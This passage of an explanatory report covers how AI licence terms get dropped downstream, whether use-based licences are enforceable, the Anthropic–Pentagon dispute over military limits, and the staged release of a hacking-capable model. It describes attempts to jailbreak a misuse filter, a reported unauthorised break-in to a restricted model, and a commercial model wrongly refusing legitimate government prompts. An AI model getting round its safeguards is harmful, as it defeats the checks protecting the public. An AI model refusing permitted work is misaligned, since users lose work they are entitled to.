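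| Step | What had to survive | Survival rate | Study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model to derived model | Any licence label | 85% | Laufer and colleagues |
| Dataset to model | AI-specific licence label | 55.8% | Jewitt and colleagues, *Don't Trust the Label* |
| Model to application | AI-specific licence label | 0.4% | Jewitt and colleagues, *From Hugging Face to GitHub* |
| Model to application | AI-specific licence label | 4.2% | Jewitt and colleagues, *Don't Trust the Label* |
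| Model to application | Copyright notice of a permissively licensed model | 5.75% | Jewitt and colleagues, *Permissive-Washing* |

People who modify a model usually keep its licence label, but people who build software on it rarely do. One likely reason is that modified models go back onto Hugging Face, where the licence is a standard part of the listing. Application developers work on GitHub, where they choose a licence for their own code and may not think about the model's. The model's terms therefore tend to be dropped at the last step before the software reaches users.

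The 85 per cent figure probably overstates how often people keep restrictive licences. It covers all licences, and most models have permissive ones, which people have little reason to change. When the licence label did change, the new licence was usually less restrictive. Google's Gemma licence requires anyone who passes on the model or a derivative to include a copy of the agreement, but when derivatives of Gemma changed licence, they most often switched to Apache 2.0 or MIT, which allow almost any use. Someone who downloads such a derivative sees only the new label and may never learn which uses Google forbids.

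The two audits counted differently, so the rise from 0.4 to 4.2 per cent between them does not mean that developers became more careful. The later audit included only models whose developers had declared their training data, about 7 per cent of those on Hugging Face. It also counted chains, so an application whose model had ten training datasets could count ten times. Of the 321 applications that used StarCoder, a popular model for writing code, and had a known licence, 314 had dropped the model's use-based label.

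The audit of permissive licences suggests that carelessness explains more of the loss than any wish to escape the bans. Keeping a copyright notice takes almost no effort and restricts nobody, yet only 5.75 per cent of applications kept it. The original developers were careless too, since 95.8 per cent of permissively labelled models lacked the text of their own licence, which left application developers without a copy to pass on.

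### A lost label is not a forbidden use

None of these studies looked at what people did with the models. An app may omit StarCoder's restrictions without anyone using it for a forbidden purpose, and a surveillance company could keep every licence file and still ignore the terms. Companies that use a model only on their own systems may publish no code, so a search of GitHub would miss them.

Some of the missing labels may not breach the duty to pass the terms on. The audits looked for programs that load a model by its name on Hugging Face. Such a program often contains no copy of the model and downloads it when someone runs the program. The developer could argue that they had passed on only their own code, and that users got the model, with its licence, from Hugging Face. The AI-specific licences also commonly let developers choose a different licence for their own code, as long as they include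 the model's terms. The 2025 audit searched for those terms in licence and notice files, so it would probably have missed a link to them in the program's instructions.

The loss still matters because people can't follow a rule they have never heard of. A company that takes an app from GitHub and sells it to a police force may believe that nothing restricts how the police use it.

Measuring forbidden uses directly would be much harder. McDuff and colleagues wrote in 2025 that tools for tracking compliance with the terms were "severely lacking". Software can detect that a program contains a certain model but not, in general, what the program's owner uses it for. The researchers suggested hidden marks in a model or its output to help trace the source of harmful material, and a public forum for reporting violations. A mark might show that a fake news article came from a particular model, but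 it would be less useful against a company that used the model to sort through people's private messages, because outsiders would never see the output.

### Is there a copyright to license?

Henderson and Lemley doubt that even a developer who discovers a forbidden use could do much about it, because a copyright licence works only if somebody owns a copyright, and US copyright law requires a human author. Developers select the data and the training method, but an automated process then sets the billions of numbers that make up a model's weights. Nobody chooses those numbers the way a programmer chooses each line of a program.

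The US Copyright Office has compared a person who prompts an AI model to a client who instructs a commissioned artist and so is not the author of the picture. Henderson and Lemley think the same reasoning may apply to a developer who trains a model. Even if a court found enough human creativity in the training, it might decide that the model's weights are functional, like a method or procedure, which copyright does not protect.

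A developer could reply that the weights contain parts of copyrighted books and articles from the training data. But those copyrights usually belong to other people, many of whom are suing AI companies. The companies have tended to argue in court that such memorisation is rare or impossible, so they would damage their defence by claiming that the weights contain this text.

Without copyright, the developer has to treat the licence as a contract, which binds only the people who agreed to it. A user who clicked "accept" on Meta's website may have a contract with Meta. If that user uploads the model elsewhere, the next person to download it may not have agreed to any terms. Use-based licences were supposed to deal with this situation, and the audits suggest it is common.

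Even if the right person has agreed to a licence, a court might not enforce it. In the United States, state law governs contracts, and federal copyright law overrides state rules that amount to a private form of copyright. Some courts have therefore refused to enforce contracts that forbid copying that copyright law allows. Henderson and Lemley think a ban on using a model to build a competitor is the term most likely to fail for this reason. A specific ban on deceiving people has a better chance of being enforced, because it has less to do with copying and serves a public interest.

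Laws against hacking probably don't help vendors enforce these terms either. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that people who are allowed to use a computer system do not commit a federal hacking offence merely by using it for a forbidden purpose. Someone who downloads a model with permission and removes its safety filter is in a similar position.

Henderson and Lemley's argument is persuasive on copyright, and Chae and colleagues also consider model weights unlikely to qualify for protection. But the argument is a prediction about how judges would rule. Henderson and Lemley accept that courts might enforce some terms against users who had actually agreed to them, and that US appeals courts disagree about when copyright law overrides a contract. They also mainly analyse US law, although they cite scholars who have raised similar doubts about copyright in Canada and the EU.

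### Has anyone enforced the terms?

The closest thing to enforcement that Henderson and Lemley describe is Meta's attempt to stop people copying LLaMA. After the model leaked, Meta sent copyright notices to get unofficial copies taken down, but it gave up as the model spread and people began to contest the notices. In 2025, McDuff and colleagues still described licence clauses that restrict use as untested in court.

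Developers have had clear cases to bring. Almost every licence for a downloadable image generator would prohibit making sexual images of real people without their consent, and many people have used the models to make such images. In August 2024 the San Francisco City Attorney sued the owners of websites that produced them with modified open models. The city relied on California's business law, so it did not have to show that anyone owned the weights or had accepted a licence.

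Some of the developers are among the largest companies in the world, so cost alone doesn't explain why they held back. Henderson and Lemley suggest that winning could also hurt them, because they collect training data from websites whose terms often forbid it. If a court strictly enforced a developer's own terms, website owners could use the ruling against that developer. Companies may also care more about stopping competitors than misuse, so the first terms they sue over may not be the ones that protect the public.

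### Who complies anyway

A licence can influence people even if a court would not enforce it. Henderson and Lemley accept that corporate users may follow the terms to avoid a long and expensive lawsuit, and they cite Tess Wilkinson-Ryan's finding that people feel they should keep to a contract even when it is legally unenforceable. A company's lawyers can't be sure how a judge would rule, and following the licence may be only a small burden. If the burden is large, a cautious company can switch to a permissively licensed model.

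This kind of compliance matters most for legal, commercial uses. A fraudster who already risks prison has little reason to worry about breaching a licence, but a company that wants to sell a surveillance product openly has a reputation and assets to lose, and its customers may ask about its licences. Use-based terms might well deter such a company from using a particular model, though Henderson and Lemley give no figures on how often that happens.

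The terms can also deter people whom the developer has no good reason to stop. Meta's licence for Llama 3.2 forbids users to get round its safety measures and makes no exception for researchers testing them. A careful university may therefore call off a test, even though the ban does not stop people who want to misuse the model from removing its safeguards.

Some organisations have stopped relying on the licence to prevent harm. According to *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026), a group that assesses whether AI systems qualify as digital public goods moved its "do no harm" test out of the licence and into other criteria, partly because licence terms could not be enforced against later users.

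California has tried to strengthen licence terms through its AI Transparency Act, which requires AI companies to build hidden labels into the content their systems generate and to require licensees to keep that function working. If a company learns that a licensee has disabled it, the company must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. Henderson and Lemley doubt that this will work for downloadable models, because the company may be unable to enforce the licence. But the Act itself orders the licensee to stop, which could give the state a claim that does not depend on copyright. The state would still have to find the licensee, and someone who got an unofficial copy of the model might argue that they never had a licence to revoke.

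### Developers that dropped the terms

Developers can also end a restriction by releasing the next version on looser terms. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, restricted how people could use its V3 model, which it described in a December 2024 report. No more than a year later, by the time McDuff and colleagues published their 2025 paper, DeepSeek had released a newer model, R1, under the MIT licence, which contains no list of forbidden uses. Some of DeepSeek's popular models still carried its restrictive licence in January 2026, according to Chae and colleagues, but users who objected to it could choose R1.

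Meta removed a restriction that had protected it from competitors more than it had protected the public. The Llama 2 licence of 18 July 2023 banned people from using the model or its output to improve other large language models. The Llama 3.1 licence, issued a year and five days later on 23 July 2024, dropped the ban and instead required developers of derived models to put "Llama" at the start of the name. Meta kept its list of banned harmful uses, although it later made an exception for some military users.

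A licence restriction can also affect products built on the licensed material. The Allen Institute for AI, an American research organisation, first released its Dolma training dataset under a licence with use restrictions, then switched to a standard open one. McDuff and colleagues report that the switch made it possible to release the OLMo models, which were trained on Dolma, under Apache 2.0, a licence that does not limit how the models are used.

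Tightening a model's licence is much harder than loosening it. A developer that loosens its terms can offer the new ones to everyone at once, and users have good reason to accept. If it later tightens them, people who already have a copy under the open licence can generally keep using and sharing it on the old terms. Stable Diffusion began with use restrictions, moved to an open-source licence and later returned to a restrictive one.

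## How long do AI companies' limits on military use last?

OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic have all loosened limits on military use of their AI models. Google's pledge against weapons work lasted about six years and eight months. OpenAI deleted its ban on military use in January 2024 and two years later agreed to let the Pentagon use its models for "all lawful purposes", with some stated limits. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions on military work but refused to drop the last two. The Pentagon then declared the company a security risk and replaced its models within eight months.

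### How OpenAI and Google dropped their bans

Until 10 January 2024, OpenAI's usage policy banned activity with a "high risk of physical harm" and gave "weapons development" and "military and warfare" as examples. In the new version, OpenAI told users not to "harm yourself or others" and gave "develop or use weapons" as an example, but no longer mentioned the military. OpenAI did not announce the change, according to The Intercept's *OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”*. The company described it as part of a rewrite to make the page "clearer" and "more readable".

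The old wording seemed to rule out any work for an army. Under the new wording, an army could use ChatGPT to write code or process purchase orders, as long as the work didn't count as developing or using weapons. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist of technology, told The Intercept that OpenAI might now support military operations if it defined weapons development narrowly. Heidy Khlaaf, an engineering director at the security firm Trail of Bits, thought the new policy emphasised "flexibility and compliance with the law". Two years later, the Pentagon would accept no limit other than compliance with the law.

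OpenAI at first said it made the change for clarity. In a later email, its spokesman added that the company wanted to do some national security work, such as cybersecurity tools for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. The second explanation is more convincing, because "military and warfare" was already one of the clearest phrases in the policy.

Users may have broken the ban before OpenAI deleted it. Judging by some of the custom chatbots on OpenAI's site, US military staff seem to have been using ChatGPT already to speed up paperwork. In 2023 OpenAI had declined to say whether it would enforce the ban.

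In June 2018, after employees protested against its work on a Pentagon project, Google pledged not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. It dropped the pledge in February 2025, and in April 2026 it signed a deal that allows its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". If the deal covers models from Google DeepMind, it could also conflict with the ban on military use that DeepMind's founders reportedly secured. Meta made a narrower change when it exempted some military users from its limits on Llama.

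OpenAI and Google each deleted a public rule before signing a contract that would have conflicted with it. Google did so 14 months before and OpenAI just over two years before. Anyone who compared versions of the policies would have had some warning, but could not have told from the deletions how far the later contracts would go.

### The limits Anthropic kept

US intelligence and defence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon also used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security work. By January 2026, the usage policy for the Pentagon's partners had fewer restrictions than the commercial one, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The partners' policy allowed them to analyse foreign intelligence, carry out offensive cyber operations and do some kinds of intelligence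 collection. It forbade "mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare" throughout.

The court called this policy "a purely contractual limit". Once Anthropic had supplied the model to the Pentagon or one of its contractors, it could not see the prompts, alter the model or shut it down. Claude Gov included a tool that recorded a risk score for prompts, but Anthropic had no access to the scores. The military is not known to have used Claude for mass surveillance, but Anthropic would probably have learned of such use only if someone had told the company.

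For a while the Pentagon accepted these terms. Its security agency cleared Anthropic for top-secret work after 18 months of vetting, and in July 2025 the Pentagon signed a two-year agreement with the company worth up to $200 million. That autumn the two sides discussed putting Claude on GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's new AI platform for unclassified work. The Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but kept the same two.

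Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave different reasons for the limits on surveillance and weapons. He argued that AI makes possible new kinds of surveillance that existing law "was not written to address". For example, a model could gather more information about Americans than the user had intended. He said Claude was not reliable enough for use in weapons, given the harm a mistake could cause. The objection to weapons could in principle lapse as models improve, much like Axon's objection to face matching. The objection to surveillance would remain until the law changed, and better models might strengthen it.

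### The demand for "any lawful use"

On 9 January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to put an "any lawful use" provision into every contract for AI services. The Pentagon had 180 days to comply, according to Brianna Rosen's *The Pentagon-Anthropic dispute reflects governance failures*. The General Services Administration, which buys for civilian agencies, has drafted its own clause, so the demand may spread beyond the military.

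Under an "any lawful use" clause, the only limits are the law and, depending on the wording, the customer's own policies, which the customer can change. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, which requires rigorous testing before deployment, is one such policy. The Pentagon can change it without a vote in Congress, though Rosen notes that updating such directives usually takes a long time.

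The Pentagon was making the same demand of OpenAI, Google and xAI. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* reported that all three had already agreed that their safeguards for ordinary users would not apply to unclassified work for the Pentagon. A senior official claimed that one of them had also accepted "all lawful purposes" for classified work, and that the other two were more flexible than Anthropic.

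A military operation made the negotiations harder. On 3 January US forces captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, reportedly with the help of Claude, which the military used through Palantir, a defence software company. The official told Axios that an Anthropic executive had asked Palantir whether Claude was involved, in a way that implied disapproval. Anthropic denied discussing specific operations with the Pentagon, or with partners outside routine technical conversations. Amodei also told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to the use, and the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found no sign that the company had tried to stop it. The Pentagon still cited the episode as a reason to doubt that Claude would keep working in a crisis.

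Hegseth met Amodei on 24 February. He called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" but said other vendors had never raised them. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept "all lawful uses". If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems. Or he might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the limits. Amodei replied publicly on 26 February that Anthropic "cannot in good conscience" agree.

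At 3:47 p.m. on 27 February, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced that no military contractor could do any business with Anthropic, even business unrelated to the military. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, and later that week the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its departments 180 days to remove Claude.

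### What OpenAI signed instead

OpenAI reached its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day of Trump's order. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), which uses the administration's name for the Defense Department, lists three "red lines": mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons, and high-stakes automated decisions such as "social credit" scoring. The first two closely match Anthropic's. But the contract starts by allowing "all lawful purposes", and the limits that follow are narrower than the red lines.

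| | Anthropic's terms for the Pentagon | OpenAI's contract |
|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | No mass surveillance of Americans | No intentional domestic surveillance of Americans, "consistent with applicable laws" |
| Weapons | No lethal autonomous warfare | No independent direction of autonomous weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Where the model runs | On systems that Anthropic cannot see into | In the cloud, with safety software that OpenAI runs |
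| Who can check use | The Pentagon and its contractors | OpenAI also says it can verify that nobody crosses its red lines |

OpenAI's weapons limit depends on what the law and the Pentagon's policies require, so if the Pentagon stopped requiring human control for some weapon, the ban might no longer cover it. OpenAI says this can't happen, because the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stand today. The published wording partly supports this. A sentence about testing cites the Pentagon's directive by its date, 25 January 2023. But the sentence about human control has no date, so the Pentagon could argue that it refers to whatever policy is in force at the time.

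The surveillance limit became stronger within days. On 2 March OpenAI published additional wording that bars the Pentagon from intentionally using the system for domestic surveillance of Americans. The wording also covers personal data that the government buys from companies. Buying data can let an agency avoid seeking a warrant. The Pentagon also said that its intelligence agencies, such as the National Security Agency (NSA), would not use OpenAI's services without a new agreement. But a ban on *intentional* surveillance doesn't address Amodei's worry that a model might collect more than its user intended.

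OpenAI has more practical control than Anthropic had. It can run and update classifiers, programs that detect forbidden requests, and it has security-cleared engineers working with the government. It can end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. Microsoft could cut off Unit 8200's services because it hosted them, and OpenAI is in a similar position. OpenAI also will not put its models on "edge" devices, meaning computers in the field or on a weapon. It argues that a fully autonomous weapon would need a model on the device.

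That argument is reasonable for a drone that has to keep flying after it loses its connection, but less reassuring for a weapon with a reliable data link. It doesn't apply to software that suggests targets for a person to approve. Rosen points out that militaries already use AI this way, including in Gaza, Ukraine and Iran. She adds that neither company's agreement forbids mass surveillance of foreigners.

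OpenAI's bans are therefore narrower than Anthropic's were, but OpenAI can check compliance at least in part, which Anthropic could not do. This makes the Pentagon's preference for OpenAI a little odd. Emil Michael, who negotiated with Anthropic for the Pentagon, justified the designation partly by warning that the company could "alter system guardrails and model weights". But OpenAI says it keeps "full discretion" over its safety software, so it could probably block a military request more easily than Anthropic could. The Pentagon may have cared less about a vendor's technical power than about whether the vendor had accepted the Pentagon's right to decide.

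### Two courts, two laws

The Pentagon had designated Anthropic under two laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. One law, from 2010, concerns the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled that Anthropic did not fit this description. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. She also found that officials had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising them, and had not given it a proper chance to respond beforehand.

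The government's own conduct counted against it. In one meeting, Hegseth had threatened to treat Anthropic both as essential to national security and as a danger to it. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal notice, Michael emailed Amodei about the latest draft contract and wrote that "we are very close here". In April, officials were discussing how to work with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the NSA had begun using the model, according to news reports.

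The second law, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, is broader. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the majority held that the law covers the risk that "any person" may "manipulate" a product to "deny" its function. The majority wrote that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", so the law can apply even if the vendor has no bad motive.

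Anthropic had argued that it could not switch off a model the military was already using. The majority replied that Anthropic shapes each new version through training, and that the Pentagon could not keep using old models "trapped in amber". This is a fair point about updates, since a buyer that wants the newest model has to accept whatever the vendor has trained into it, but it applies to every AI company. The Pentagon and cloud providers also tested each new Claude model before it went into use, which would have given them a chance to notice new limits.

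The two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin thought the Pentagon was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism. The appeals court thought the Pentagon had excluded the company for refusing a contract term it considered essential. The appeals court's view is probably more worrying for other vendors, because they can avoid criticising the government in public but can't keep a limit on military use without refusing this term.

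Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, thought Congress had meant the law for deceptive acts, not a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of its restrictions. She warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label. OpenAI might be vulnerable under the majority's reading, because blocking a request is one way to "deny" a product's function. If so, its limits will last only as long as the Pentagon tolerates them.

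The ruling leaves the designation under the 2018 law in place, although Lin set aside the other one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic argues that the decision gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the court will probably agree, because it has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018. The case was still open in mid-November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

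Even a complete victory in court would not force the Pentagon to accept Anthropic's limits. Lin wrote that the Pentagon is free to choose its AI vendor, and Anthropic did not dispute this. The courts are deciding how far the government can go in punishing a company that refuses its terms.

### Who should set the limits?

One argument for "any lawful use" is that voters can remove a president and Congress can pass laws about weapons and surveillance, but nobody elected Anthropic's managers. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the government when Anthropic first brought its appeal. Joel Thayer, a senior fellow there, accepts that a company may criticise the government and refuse its business, but he objects to a company becoming part of military systems while "reserving a private veto over lawful operations".

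The military also needs tools that work when it needs them. The official who spoke to Axios said there was a large grey area around Anthropic's two bans. Suppose an analyst uses Claude to search a large collection of messages for a foreign agent, and the collection includes some messages from Americans. Whether this counts as mass surveillance of Americans could depend on how many of the messages are theirs and what the analyst does with them. The official said it was unworkable to negotiate such cases one by one, or to have Claude unexpectedly refuse a task. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported that the court's majority also feared "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly".

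Some evidence supports this concern. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency, although Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. Michael also said that at a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic's leaders told the Pentagon it would have to call them in real time for an exception to either ban. If this is accurate, it would be a serious flaw for a military customer, because commanders can plan around a fixed rule but can't know in advance whether Anthropic would grant an exception.

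Anthropic's two bans were fixed in advance, though, and the version of Claude that the military used had no mechanism for enforcing them. Amodei said the company had never tried to limit military use "in an ad hoc manner". The fear of a sudden shutdown therefore applies more to limits built into a model or its hosting than to limits in a contract. Contract limits still burden the customer, because officers have to decide whether a planned use is allowed and may give up a legitimate one out of caution.

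One argument for letting vendors set limits is that the law has gaps. Congress has not settled what AI may do with information about Americans, and much of the policy on autonomous weapons comes from the Pentagon itself. Permission for "any lawful use" can therefore cover uses that are legal only because no one has thought to ban them yet. Another argument is that a company that knows how its model fails may be better placed than a legislator to say which jobs the model can't do safely. Car makers similarly limit how much their vehicles can tow, and few people consider that a veto over the driver.

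This comparison works better for weapons than for surveillance. Amodei's case against autonomous weapons was about Claude's reliability, which Anthropic knows a lot about. Mass surveillance is mainly a question of rights, on which the company has no special authority, though it can still decline to take part, as any seller can. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that he wanted control over military decisions.

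Rosen agrees that the law has gaps but doesn't think contracts can fill them. Company lawyers and officials negotiate these terms in private, often in a hurry and without Congress. A company can also drop a limit as easily as it adopted one, as OpenAI and Google did. Her argument is a persuasive reason to pass laws, but a weaker reason for vendors to give up their limits in the meantime, because that would leave even less to fill the gaps.

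Thayer accepts that a company may decline to sell, and Anthropic accepts that the government makes military decisions. They disagree mainly about a vendor that the military already depends on. The government can reasonably ask such a vendor to keep supplying its product until a replacement is ready, and Anthropic offered to do that. Barring the vendor from unrelated business with other companies, as Hegseth tried to do, is much harder to justify, and Lin found that the law did not give him that power.

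### When the customer changes supplier

In February, the official who spoke to Axios conceded that Claude would be difficult to replace quickly, because the other companies were "just behind" in specialised government work. Claude had been the first model on the Pentagon's classified networks. In September, Michael said that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The 180 days had run out at the start of that month, so the move was slightly late. The work on Maven, a Palantir system that helps commanders analyse intelligence, had moved "months ago".

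By mid-October the replacement seemed to be complete. *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI* (Stan, 2026) quoted Palantir's technology chief as saying that "it's already been replaced" and reported his claim that operations weren't affected. Michael told reporters that Maven's users liked newer versions of ChatGPT "a lot better" than Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster. Both men had an interest in describing the change as painless. One official told Vincent that they could do in 20 minutes with Claude at home what took four hours on government systems. But the official attributed the difference to features that GenAI.mil lacked, such as the ability to build AI agents, so the comparison doesn't show that Claude is the better model.

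If Anthropic's limits were meant to keep Claude out of mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, they have held as far as anyone knows. They had been in force for at least eleven months when Anthropic refused to drop them, and the company went to court over the consequences. Losing a contract makes a limit more secure in one narrow sense, because a former customer can no longer break the terms.

If the limits were meant to stop the government from using AI in these ways at all, they caused little delay. The military kept using Claude during the phase-out, reportedly in its war with Iran, so it never had to do without a leading model. It now has models from companies that accepted broader terms. Amazon's ban on police use of face recognition had the same weakness, because police could buy from other companies. They could do so at once, whereas the Pentagon needed several months to replace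 Claude on its classified networks.

But the Pentagon still faces some limits after changing supplier. OpenAI's contract also restricts surveillance of Americans and autonomous weapons, and OpenAI can check some of the use. Whether the limits are weaker overall depends on how the Pentagon interprets phrases such as "consistent with applicable laws". Anthropic's refusal may have helped to get those restrictions into OpenAI's contract, because it drew public attention to both subjects just as OpenAI was signing. OpenAI added its stronger surveillance wording three days after Trump's order, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it, since OpenAI says it already had the same red lines.

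The cost to Anthropic may affect what other companies do. According to Reuters, Anthropic says the designation cost it billions of dollars in business. Employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief supporting Anthropic, but their employers now have less reason to copy it. A vendor that considers refusing has to weigh not only the loss of one contract but also the possible loss of customers who work for the military.

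The next refusal would probably also have less effect. Michael told reporters that relying on a single model had been a mistake regardless of the dispute, and that the Pentagon's first priority was to have several. ChatGPT and Grok already run on Maven, so if another vendor objected, the military could move its work elsewhere much faster than it did with Anthropic.

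## How soon is a withheld capability open to everyone?

In April 2026 Anthropic announced a model that it considered too good at hacking to sell to the public. Nine weeks later anyone could buy a model of the same class with its hacking abilities blocked. Almost eight months after the announcement, only organisations that Anthropic has vetted can use the unblocked version. By one estimate, the best open-weight model in October was still six to seven months behind the best closed models at hacking, so it had probably not yet matched the model announced in April.

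A withheld capability can reach everyone when the vendor widens access or a rival offers an equivalent without the limit. A vendor that hosts its model can add safeguards as it widens access, but once a rival publishes the weights of an equivalent model, anyone willing to switch can avoid those safeguards.

### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, according to the company's *Project Glasswing* (2026). It had found thousands of serious flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic gave access to 11 partners, including Apple, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. They were to use it to find and fix flaws before attackers had anything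 similar. Anthropic did not plan to put Mythos Preview on general sale, but it hoped to offer similarly capable models to everyone once it could block their most dangerous output.

It then widened access in steps, a practice known as staged release.

| Date in 2026 | Who gained access |
|---|---|
| 7 April | About 50 partners, to Mythos Preview |
| 2 June | About 150 more organisations, subject to security requirements |
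| 9 June | The public, to Claude Fable 5, with hacking requests blocked; existing partners, to Claude Mythos 5 |
| 21 August | Business customers, to Mythos 5 scans of their own code |
| 6 October | Security teams that apply and qualify, through a programme with three levels of access |

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 are the same model. Fable 5 uses classifiers to check for misuse. If a request seems to concern hacking, biology or chemistry, or seems to be part of an effort to collect answers for training a competing model, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user is notified. Anthropic reported that this affected fewer than 5 per cent of sessions. Partners with access to Mythos 5 use it without the hacking filter.

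For the public, Anthropic had replaced a list of approved customers with a filter on requests. Someone who wanted to misuse the model now had to phrase a forbidden request so that it got through the filter, rather than get an approved account. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats the safeguards on almost any request, and found none. But the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, made progress towards one in a short initial test. Anthropic thought such methods were probably impossible to rule out, and aimed to make them slow and costly enough that it could catch people before they used them at scale.

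Anthropic decided quickly to release Fable 5. According to its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), published on 2 June, neither Anthropic nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had yet built strong enough safeguards. A week later, Anthropic said its safeguards were ready. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) noted how fast the company had gone from treating the model as too disruptive for the public to selling a version of it.

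The most plausible explanation is that Anthropic settled for a cruder filter. On 2 June it had said that the difficulty was making safeguards both strong and precise. Fable 5's filter was imprecise. It sent most biology and chemistry questions to the older model, and Anthropic admitted that it was stricter than ideal. Like Axon with face matching, Anthropic set a condition for ending its restriction and judged for itself when it had met it, although in Anthropic's case outsiders had tried to break the filter first.

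Three days after the launch, Anthropic suspended access to both models because of a US export control directive. Cyber Security News dates the suspension to 12 June. Anthropic later restored access to both.

Access to the hacking abilities has widened more slowly. Since August, business customers have been able to use Mythos 5 through Claude Security, which scans a company's code and returns a list of flaws with suggested fixes. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), this carries much less risk than direct access, because customers receive only those results and cannot ask the model to attack something. The latest version, Mythos 5.2, is still available only to vetted organisations, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. The restriction on Mythos-class models therefore lasted nine weeks for most uses, but for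 hacking it has not yet ended.

### A reported break-in on the first day

Some people may have got round the customer list. Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it. One member worked as a contractor for Anthropic, according to Fortune (2026). The group used details of Anthropic's past practices, which hackers had obtained from the AI training start-up Mercor, to guess where to find the model. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that members supported their story with screenshots and a live demonstration, and a source said they had not used the model for cybersecurity.

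Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access through a supplier's systems, but did not confirm it. If the report is right, vetting failed within a day, faster than it did for LLaMA. But the group seems to have used the model where it was running, without copying its weights, so Anthropic could still lock the group out, which Meta could not do after LLaMA leaked.

### What the rivals did

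OpenAI released a closed rival, GPT-5.5, on 23 April, 16 days after Anthropic's announcement. According to AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 showed some of the largest jumps in hacking ability since the institute began its tests in 2023.

Access to the capability remained limited, because OpenAI also vets security researchers and organisations before giving them its less restricted models. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described OpenAI's arrangement as a two-tier system similar to Anthropic's. A criminal gains little from a second vendor if both turn criminals away. But competition for the same security customers may push both vendors to approve more of them, and organisations had already spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access.

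Z.ai, a Chinese company that publishes its models' weights, restricted access to GLM-5.3 for only about two weeks. It announced the model in mid-August, at first gave it only to selected security partners, and then released the weights under the permissive MIT licence. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasted this temporary measure with the lasting registration rules at OpenAI and Anthropic. Baptista and Chen quoted an observer who believed Z.ai was the first Chinese laboratory to publicly give safety as its reason for delaying a release of weights.

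Z.ai had also said that only verified users would get the most sensitive hacking functions. It can enforce this limit on its own service but not on downloaded copies. The two weeks gave Z.ai's partners time to test the model but left everyone else very little time to fix the flaws those partners found.

Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known flaws, ahead of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn flaws into working attacks, it ranked third among the models Z.ai tested, behind those two, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). These results do not show that GLM-5.3 had caught up with Mythos 5, because Anthropic designed Fable 5 to block hacking, and its score may be well below what the same model can do without the filter.

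### How far behind are open-weight models?

Researchers usually measure the lag by taking an open-weight model's score on some test and looking for the first closed model that did at least as well. yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*, uses this formula:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − date when a closed model first reached its score

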